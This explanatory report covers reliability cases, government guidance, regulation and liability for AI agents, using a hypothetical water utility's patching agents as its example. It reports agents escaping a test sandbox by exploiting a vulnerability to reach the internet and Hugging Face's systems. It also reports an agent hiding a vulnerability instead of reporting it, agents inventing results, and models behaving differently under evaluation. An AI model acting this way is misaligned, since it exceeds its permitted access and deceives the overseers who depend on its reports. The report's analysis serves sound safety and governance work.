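| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | Yes |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | Yes |
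| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | No |

Waymo had almost four times as many disengagements as Zoox, but its cars drove about 2.7 million miles compared with Zoox's 100,000 or so, so its rate per mile was a seventh of Zoox's.

To estimate the trend, Pan and colleagues assumed that the expected number of disengagements in month *t* is:

miles driven × exp(α + β*t*)

A negative β means that the disengagement rate per mile is falling. Waymo's β was −0.021, with a standard error of 0.011 under the usual Poisson model, which suggested a slight improvement. That model assumes that the variance of the monthly counts equals their mean, but the variance of Waymo's counts was 2.03 times their mean, perhaps because disengagements clustered in certain months or the cars changed routes. Pan and colleagues therefore multiplied the standard error by √2.03, which raised it to 0.016. The resulting 95% interval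 runs from a fall of about 5% a month to a rise of 1%, so the data are consistent with no change.

They conclude that a company with such a result should keep monitoring instead of reporting progress. The result doesn't mean that Waymo's cars failed to improve, and the records are too old to describe its current cars. Disengagements also aren't crashes, and counting them misses dangerous driving in which nobody took over.

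Agents need a similar measure of use. The utility could count installations for the actuator and notices for the reader, recording the model version with each one. It would have to gather these figures itself, because Pan and colleagues found no public collection that links agents' failures in the field to how much the agents were used.

### What a reliability case contains

A reliability case is a written argument, with evidence, that a given version of a system is dependable enough for a stated use. It resembles the safety case, which many industries adopted after disasters such as the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Using the headings from Pan and colleagues, the utility's case for patching print servers without approval might look like this:

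| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Intended function | Install routine patches before the deadline |
| Operating conditions | Ten named print servers, listed types of patch, and fixed versions of the model, prompts and tools |
| Failure definition | A broken server, a missed deadline, or any change outside the approved types |
| Measures | Failures per 100 installations, and hours until someone notices |
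| Tests | The replay, the planted faults and the 300 approved installations |
| Monitoring | A separate program that checks every server each night |
| Limits and renewal | No connection to the control network, and a review after any change to the system |

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) recommends keeping three kinds of argument separate. A risk argument explains how the system controls each hazard, for example by making a disk copy before every installation. A confidence argument gives reasons to trust the evidence, such as who tested the copies and how. An operational argument covers what staff must keep doing, such as practising a restoration every month. If they stop practising, the safety case no longer holds, even if the software hasn't changed.

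### When the supplier changes the model

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on robots, lists changes that can invalidate a claim about a deployed system, including new models, tools, users, tasks and authority policies. A small change may need only a few targeted tests, while a change to the system's core behaviour or its powers may need a full evaluation.

The utility's case should state what each claim depends on, so that the engineer can see which claims lapse when something changes. If the supplier replaces the model, the actuator's account still has no rights on the pump controllers, so that claim holds, but any claim based on the 300 clean installations lapses because the old model carried them out.

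The utility should require the supplier to announce updates and keep the old version available during testing. It can then replay the 960 old patches with both versions and compare the results one by one. Suppose the old model handled 912 correctly (95%) and the new one handles 931 (97%). The new model may still have broken 21 cases that used to work while fixing 40 others, and the engineer needs to look at those 21 before approving the update. The new version then works beside staff for a while before it installs anything. Running a small set of fixed cases every night would help detect changes that the supplier didn't announce.

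*Soei* (2026) proposes automating this for programming agents, which lose authority if a model upgrade makes certain measures worse. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds that the evidence needs dates and links to earlier versions.

Under these rules, if the supplier replaces the model every six months, the utility's agents will never complete 300 installations on one version, because that takes seven and a half months. Keeping the old model longer would help only until the supplier retires it. The utility could count installations by earlier versions as weaker evidence if the comparison finds no important differences, but this assumes that the replay covers whatever has changed. Otherwise, it can require the engineer's approval permanently or rely on limits that don't depend on the model.

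### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the aircraft without automatic fire suppression. The year before, the manufacturer had completed a safety case that took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, called the Nimrod aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). According to passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave said that 40% of the risks remained open or poorly controlled, including the one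 that destroyed the aircraft. The engineers and crews at its home base had no part in the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

The utility could make the same mistake with its 300 clean installations. A good record is evidence of reliability, but it may also lead people to stop looking for faults, and it is weak evidence once conditions have changed. The Nimrods, for example, were older and flying more missions by the time of the accident.

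Leveson, who developed STPA, argues that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because their writers set out to show that a system is safe and look for evidence that supports that conclusion. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept that the risk is credible, but reject the claim that people only write safety cases after finishing the design.

Haddon-Cave wants to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", make them short and easy to understand, and have the people who operate and maintain the equipment help write them. Hawkins instead requires the writers, after each step of the argument, to look for reasons it could be wrong and deal with them, before independent reviewers do the same. For the utility, one challenge might be that the list of print servers is out of date. The writers could answer it with an automatic check before each installation, and keep the challenge on record so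 later readers can judge the answer.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes such a review of a case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind had argued that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, because it lacked the necessary stealth and awareness of its situation. Six reviewers, working about a day a week for three months, set out to show that the model was not safe. They found that severe harm doesn't always require stealth. In 2012, a faulty software release caused the trading firm Knight Capital to send more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lose over $460 million. In 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Both changes came through an approved route with broad access, much like the utility's patches.

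The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one or had published it only as research. Their review shows that outsiders can find important gaps in a few months, but not that such reviews prevent accidents.

Some of the remedies conflict. Haddon-Cave wants a short document, while Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues ask for models of the system, a hazard analysis and a record of remaining doubts. The utility could put the main risks and the decision on two pages for the engineer, and keep the supporting evidence separate for a reviewer. Its own staff should write the case, since they know the servers, and someone with no stake in the project should try to refute it.

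### Expected harm and hard limits

Pan and colleagues estimate risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. This estimate is useful for common, affordable failures. Suppose 1% of unapproved installations break a print server and each repair costs £200, so the expected harm is £2 per installation. If the engineer's review costs £25, it costs more than it saves even if it prevents every failure. This holds only if a compromised print server can't give an intruder access to anything more valuable.

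The calculation is much less useful for catastrophes. Suppose one installation in a million would stop the pumps, at a cost of £10 million. The expected harm is only £10 per installation, but the utility might not survive the loss, and people would be without water. Confirming that rate by the 3/*n* rule would also take more than 6,000 years at the current pace. If the true rate were one in 10,000, the expected harm would be £1,000 per installation instead of £10.

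A hard limit avoids the need for this estimate by making the action impossible for the agent. But someone still has to patch the pump controllers, and people make mistakes too. A ban on every action that could conceivably lead to disaster would also stop all useful work. The utility should therefore set hard limits for losses it couldn't recover from, and use expected harm to decide how closely to supervise everything else. The health check after each server also limits the damage one mistake can do, whereas Knight Capital's losses grew for 45 minutes because nothing stopped the orders sooner.

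### Rollback, manual work and doing without agents

Before each promotion, the utility needs a way to reverse it. Returning to the previous model restores the old behaviour but doesn't undo what the new one did, so the utility needs a list of the servers each version changed. Restoring those servers may also remove good patches and leave the servers vulnerable again. Hawkins recommends restricting or stopping a system while people assess a problem, which the utility can do only if someone else can take over the patching.

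Suppose a patch takes a person an hour and a half to install. If the agents stop for two weeks, staff have about 20 patches to do, or 30 hours of work, which two engineers could manage. If the agents had let the utility install 400 patches a month, the same two weeks would leave staff with 300 hours of work. The utility would then be under pressure to keep using agents it no longer trusted. It should increase the agents' workload only as far as staff, contractors or simpler software could take it over.

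Engineers could stay in practice by installing four of the 40 monthly patches by hand, which would take six hours. This would also show how often people fail at the same work, which the utility needs to know to judge whether the agents are an improvement.

The utility may also decide not to use agents for some or all of the work. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest considering other solutions for repetitive tasks, including reducing or dropping processes of little value. Retiring an unused server, for example, removes the need to patch it. The actuator's job is narrow enough that an ordinary program could install the approved file on the approved server without a language model. Using a language model is easier to justify for the reader, because notices come in many formats and the reader doesn't need permission to change anything.

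An agent can also stay at one stage indefinitely. If checking its proposals takes the engineer as long as preparing the patches would, and the evidence doesn't justify removing the approval step, the utility would do better to return the job to its staff.

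## Government guidance and the dispute over high-risk uses

The water utility's staged plan would eventually let agents install some patches without approval. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies published on 1 May 2026, is stricter and advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This advice is not legally binding, and the agencies disclaim responsibility for losses from relying on it.

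The agencies' countries make up the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) describes the document as the alliance's first security guidance specifically on agents. The law firm thinks the guidance could still affect suppliers through contracts. The US Defense Department plans mandatory cybersecurity requirements for the AI it buys, and Congress has told the department to draw on existing reference documents as far as possible.

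### Five kinds of risk

The guidance sorts the risks of agents into five kinds:

| Kind | What can go wrong | Example in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its job needs, or an attacker steals its identity | A calendar assistant can read everyone's meetings |
| Design and configuration | Weak checks and poor separation let an attacker move between agents | A compromised scheduling tool leads to customer accounts, then to refunds |
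| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in a way its owner didn't intend | An agent hides a vulnerability instead of reporting it |
| Structural | Connections between agents and tools spread faults | An attacker publishes a tool under a name like a legitimate one |
| Accountability | Nobody can work out what caused a harmful action | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment |

Structural risk matters most for orchestrated systems. The agencies illustrate it with agents for planning, retrieval and execution that delegate work to one another with little checking:

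1. A small flaw in the orchestration makes the agents plan the job again and again and hand off vague subtasks.
2. The extra messages and tool calls strain the system's computing resources.
3. Some steps fail, and agents invent results that later agents accept as true.
4. One agent picks a malicious or misconfigured outside tool, which sends back harmful instructions.
5. The instructions compromise another agent, and false information spreads while sensitive data leaks.

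This scenario is hypothetical, and the agencies don't estimate its probability. Some of the steps have good evidence behind them, since agents do get stuck in loops and accept false values from one another, but the full cascade is more speculative. If each of the four later steps had a 10% chance of following the one before, one flaw in 10,000 would lead to the full cascade. But an overloaded system could make several steps more likely at once, so the true rate may be much higher. A shared limit on tool calls would probably stop the cascade at the second step.

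The agencies' main demands are that organisations never give agents broad or unrestricted access, require human approval for high-impact actions, deploy agents gradually and keep full records. They want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. They also suggest that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, with a person added when the stakes are high. This safeguard is weaker than it looks because the agencies don't call for the approving agents to run on different models, and agents that share a model often make the same mistakes.

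The guidance also endorses STPA and CAST, but the agencies report no results from using either method on agents.

### What the low-risk limit would allow

The guidance doesn't define "low-risk" or "non-sensitive", and it is inconsistent about the limit. It opens by noting that agents increasingly support mission-critical work in critical infrastructure and defence. It also recommends controls for high-stakes actions, which an organisation that followed the limit would have little need for. Its conclusion advises organisations to begin with low-risk tasks, which suggests that they could later move on to riskier ones.

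CISA (2026), the US cyber agency that co-wrote the guidance, left the limit out of its announcement and mentioned only the rule against broad access. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to start with lower-risk uses and expand agents' autonomy only as confidence and assurance grow. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), another co-author, had given similar advice in May. It told organisations to "start small" and plan for failure, in a passage quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

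Read literally, the limit would rule out most of the utility's system. The actuator needs administrator rights, and some of the servers it patches connect to the control network. The orchestrator's plan is also sensitive, because a list of unpatched servers would show an intruder where to start. Only the reader clearly qualifies, because it collects public notices.

### Why the agencies want a limit

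The agencies doubt that current tests can justify riskier uses. According to the guidance, small changes in wording can alter test results, and the tests reproduce only some of the conditions of real use. The agencies conclude that these problems make reliable validation "nearly impossible". Models may also behave differently during evaluation. An organisation that can't confirm a low failure rate has good reason to avoid using agents for tasks where a single failure could do permanent harm.

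Agents have also broken out of environments built to contain them. The Australian advice of July 2026 followed a test in which OpenAI asked a group of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, to complete a benchmark of hacking ability. To get the solution, the models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability in software on OpenAI's systems, reached the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers. The incident shows that one barrier may not contain a capable agent with a strong incentive to get past it. However, OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity, so the incident can't be used to estimate how often deployed agents would do this.

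Defensive work is also hard to automate safely. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, explained why in September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker's agent gets a clear signal when an exploit works, and a failed attempt often has no consequences. A defender's agent may get no such signal, and it acts on the live systems it is supposed to protect, where a bad firewall rule can stop a business as effectively as an attack. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and be accountable for it.

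Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks this overstates attackers' freedom. In Global Security Mag's *AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders*, he points out that an attacker's agent may scan the wrong target or leave evidence that leads to an arrest. But that risk falls on the attacker and doesn't make a defender's mistake any less harmful.

### Why others oppose a general limit

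Attackers don't follow the guidance, though in September Martin reported that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks to match the record number of software patches. Two months later, the NCSC described "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that criminals and other attackers are using groups of agents originally meant for security testing, often with cheap open models. These agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. One of the tools, Artex, was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October.

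Defenders also have more vulnerabilities than their staff can fix. *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*, the trade body techUK's summary of the NCSC's 2026 annual review, reports that people cannot find and patch every flaw by hand as fast as machines discover them. If the utility bans agents from this work, its servers may stay vulnerable for longer.

Britain already uses AI for some sensitive work. Two government pilots have helped find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities across government systems, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. *When AI leaves the lab*, a government account of testing AI in cyber defence, describes a chain of six agents that examined public code for flaws, with each agent challenging the one before. One agent downgraded a finding after discovering that a backup mechanism was in place. A person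 checked every line before anyone escalated a finding. Agents can therefore be useful in sensitive work without being able to change a live system.

The NCSC co-wrote the guidance limiting agents to low-risk uses, but it is also preparing to use them in some of the most sensitive systems in the country. Its Cyber Shield project would use agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. teiss' *NCSC unveils AI-powered 'Cyber Shield' initiative for UK cyber defence* describes "red" agents that look for vulnerabilities and "blue" agents for defence.

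The November warning supports autonomous defence less than it first appears to. The NCSC found that the attackers' agents exploited familiar weaknesses, such as leaked passwords and badly configured systems, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of what it had seen. The attacks were also easy to detect, though future tools may be stealthier. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists the agency's eight recommendations, which include removing services from the public internet, limiting how many requests an account can make, and planting decoy credentials that reveal an intruder. The utility could do all of these with ordinary software. The agency expects agents to become the best defence eventually, but advises organisations not to wait for them.

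### Judging each action

The NCSC has proposed judging a defensive action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The reader's summary of a public notice does well on all five because it is only advice to a person, while patching a server that connects to the pumps does badly on most.

Another Australian document, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, would similarly allow autonomous actions if they are narrow, approved in advance and reversible. This is more useful to the utility than a general limit because it could let an agent install a routine patch on a print server but not change the firewall.

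The choice also depends on how much harm a delay does. Suppose agents would install a patch *d* days sooner than staff. Let *h* be the daily chance that an intruder exploits the hole, and *C* the cost of the intrusion. Let *p* be the extra chance that the agents install something harmful, and *D* the cost of that. For small probabilities, using agents reduces the expected loss if:

*h* × *d* × *C* > *p* × *D*

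Suppose *h* is 0.01% for an office server, the agents save 12 days and an intrusion costs £500,000. The faster patch is then worth £600. If the agents add a 1% chance of a £20,000 outage, that risk costs £200, so the utility gains by using them.

Suppose an intrusion and a bad installation would each cost £10 million on a server that connects to the pumps. The faster patch would then be worth £12,000, but the extra risk would cost £100,000. Even if attackers' agents tripled *h*, the benefit would rise only to £36,000. Without that increase, the utility's agents would reduce the expected loss only if *p* were below 0.12%. By the 3/*n* rule, confirming a failure rate that low would take 2,500 installations without a failure, or more than five years' work at the utility.

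These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why one rule for all uses is hard to defend. A rise in attacks strengthens the case for agents on ordinary servers long before it justifies them on the most critical ones. Agents also offer no gain if the patch is waiting for a maintenance window, because they can't shorten that delay.

Someone still has to establish that an action is low-risk, which Chismon considers an open research problem, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. For example, before software blocks a network route automatically, the organisation needs proof that it knows every route its clients use. AI might help by analysing the traffic logs, but a route used once a year may not appear in them.

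### What binds deployers in December 2026

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its main requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amendment in July postponed them, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses that includes critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* points out that the postponement did not change the underlying duties.

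Those duties require the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks, document it and make it accurate, robust and secure. The system must record events automatically and let people oversee it. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

The Act classes AI systems as high-risk based on what they are for, not how independently they act, although Crowell & Moring describe it as already classing high-autonomy agents as high-risk. For water supply, the list covers AI that serves as a safety component, such as a system that shuts off a pump before a pipe bursts. The Act's introductory text excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity. If the utility were in the EU, its patching agents would therefore probably fall outside the high-risk rules, even though a bad patch could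 also stop a pump.

The high-risk rules also leave a gap for systems already in use. According to the Legal 500, a system in use before the rules apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly, with separate provisions for public authorities. A company could therefore put a system into service in November 2027 and postpone compliance for years. Suppliers often replace models, so whether a new model counts as a significant change could become an important legal question.

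Other binding rules cover operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as the utility's pumps. In Britain, regulations from 2018 require large water suppliers to take proportionate measures against security risks and to report serious incidents. In the United States, mandatory standards apply to operators of the main electricity grid. Both sets of rules predate today's agents, and operators must comply with them whatever software they use. British law may soon become more specific. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, expects the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to include rules on reporting AI incidents.

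Military policy focuses on weapons. Under the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, commanders and operators must be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. The directive excludes cyber capabilities, so it doesn't cover an agent that patches military servers. The EU's AI Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

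In the United States, NIST launched an initiative on agent standards in February 2026, and Crowell & Moring reported in May that NIST was still developing its guidance. NIST's planned security controls for multi-agent systems are also unfinished.

Singapore's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, asks organisations to assess and limit risks before deployment, keep people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls and help users act responsibly. Unlike the joint guidance, it has no general rule limiting agents to low-risk uses. The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, from a non-profit group of software security specialists, lists threats such as hijacked goals, misused tools and poisoned memory. A security team can use it to check for overlooked threats, but it doesn't determine whether a particular use is acceptable.

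| Rule or framework | Does it bind deployers? | Does it address several agents together? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance | No | Yes, including cascading failures and misplaced trust between agents |
| EU AI Act | Yes, but most high-risk duties start in December 2027 | Not specifically |
| British and US rules for operational technology | Yes, for the operators they cover | Not specifically |
| US directive on weapons | Yes, within the Defense Department | Not specifically |
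| NIST's work on agents | No, and it is unfinished | Yes, in a planned set of controls |
| Singapore's framework | No | Yes, it recommends testing agents together as well as separately |
| OWASP list | No | Yes, including insecure messages between agents and cascading failures |

The binding rules in this table therefore have the least to say about orchestration.

### Who answers for harm

No special rule divides the blame when several companies' products contribute to an agent's mistake. The joint guidance tells organisations to define legal accountability in their own policies, while *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* leaves accountability with the human defender. This gives the defender a reason to check the agents' work, but it would be unfair to an engineer who approved a patch from a summary that left out the danger.

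Donald McFarlane, a board member of the security company Xcape, suggests in Global Security Mag that liability should depend on control, causation, intent and duty of care. A malicious user would be mainly responsible for an attack. A deployer would be responsible for giving an agent excessive authority, an integrator for an unsafe implementation, and a model developer for foreseeable defects or careless testing. More than one party could be liable for the same accident. This is an opinion about what the law should do, but it is a practical way to think about the utility.

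Suppose the actuator installs an unapproved patch that stops a pump:

| Possible cause | Who had most control | Record needed to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| The model ignored a condition that it had received | Model developer | The exact text the model received, and the model version |
| The orchestration software dropped the condition during a handoff | Orchestration vendor | Each message as sent and as received |
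| The actuator had rights on a server it should not have touched | The utility, as deployer | The access rules in force at that moment |

All three may be true of the same accident. The model developer could argue that the utility should have limited the actuator's rights, and the utility could reply that the vendor had promised to enforce approvals. The outcome would depend largely on their contracts, which may cap what each supplier has to pay.

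The EU's AI Act assigns duties to providers and deployers but has no separate category for orchestration vendors. A vendor that sells a complete system under its own name is normally the provider. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) notes that a deployer also becomes a provider if it substantially modifies a system or repurposes it for a high-risk use. An engineer who connects an office agent to a utility's pump controls could therefore make the utility a provider, with many more duties.

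A revised EU directive on product liability covers software, including AI, that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim compensation for injury from a defective product without proving negligence. A customer made ill by unsafe water might be able to claim against a software maker, but the water utility could not recover its own business losses under the directive.

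TechRadar reports that OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorized activity by its agents, and that none of the companies whose agents escaped from tests had yet been punished.

### The evidence that fragmented logs lose

In the utility's case, the model developer may have records of the requests to the model, while the orchestration vendor has records of the handoffs and the utility has records of the changes to its servers. If these records don't share an identifier for the job, an investigator may be unable to match an installation to the instruction that caused it. If the three organizations' clocks differ by a minute, the investigator may be unable to tell whether the engineer gave approval before or after the installation.

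A complete log can also mislead. For example, a record of the final tool call doesn't show whether an earlier handoff left out a condition. The joint guidance warns that tools may act outside the part of the system that the operator monitors, and that useful signals can be hard to find in long, repetitive logs. It recommends keeping a unified record of all exchanges between agents and giving agents no write access to logs.

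Logs are also kept for only a limited time. Crowell & Moring describe a proposed US contract clause that would make government suppliers keep logs for at least 90 days after a security incident involving government data. That wouldn't help if the supplier had deleted the relevant logs before anyone noticed the incident. The six months in the AI Act would also be too short if the utility found an intruder's change eight months after it was made. The utility's contracts should therefore set one retention period for all three sets of logs, based on how long a compromise could go unnoticed.

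The Australian document on cyber defence suggests asking vendors who is accountable when the AI makes an error, and whether they can show how to reconstruct its inputs, decisions and outputs after an incident. The utility could make that demonstration a condition of purchase. It would run a test installation with one instruction deliberately omitted, then give the logs to someone who had not seen the test. If that person can't find the handoff where the instruction disappeared, the utility probably couldn't find a similar failure after a real accident.
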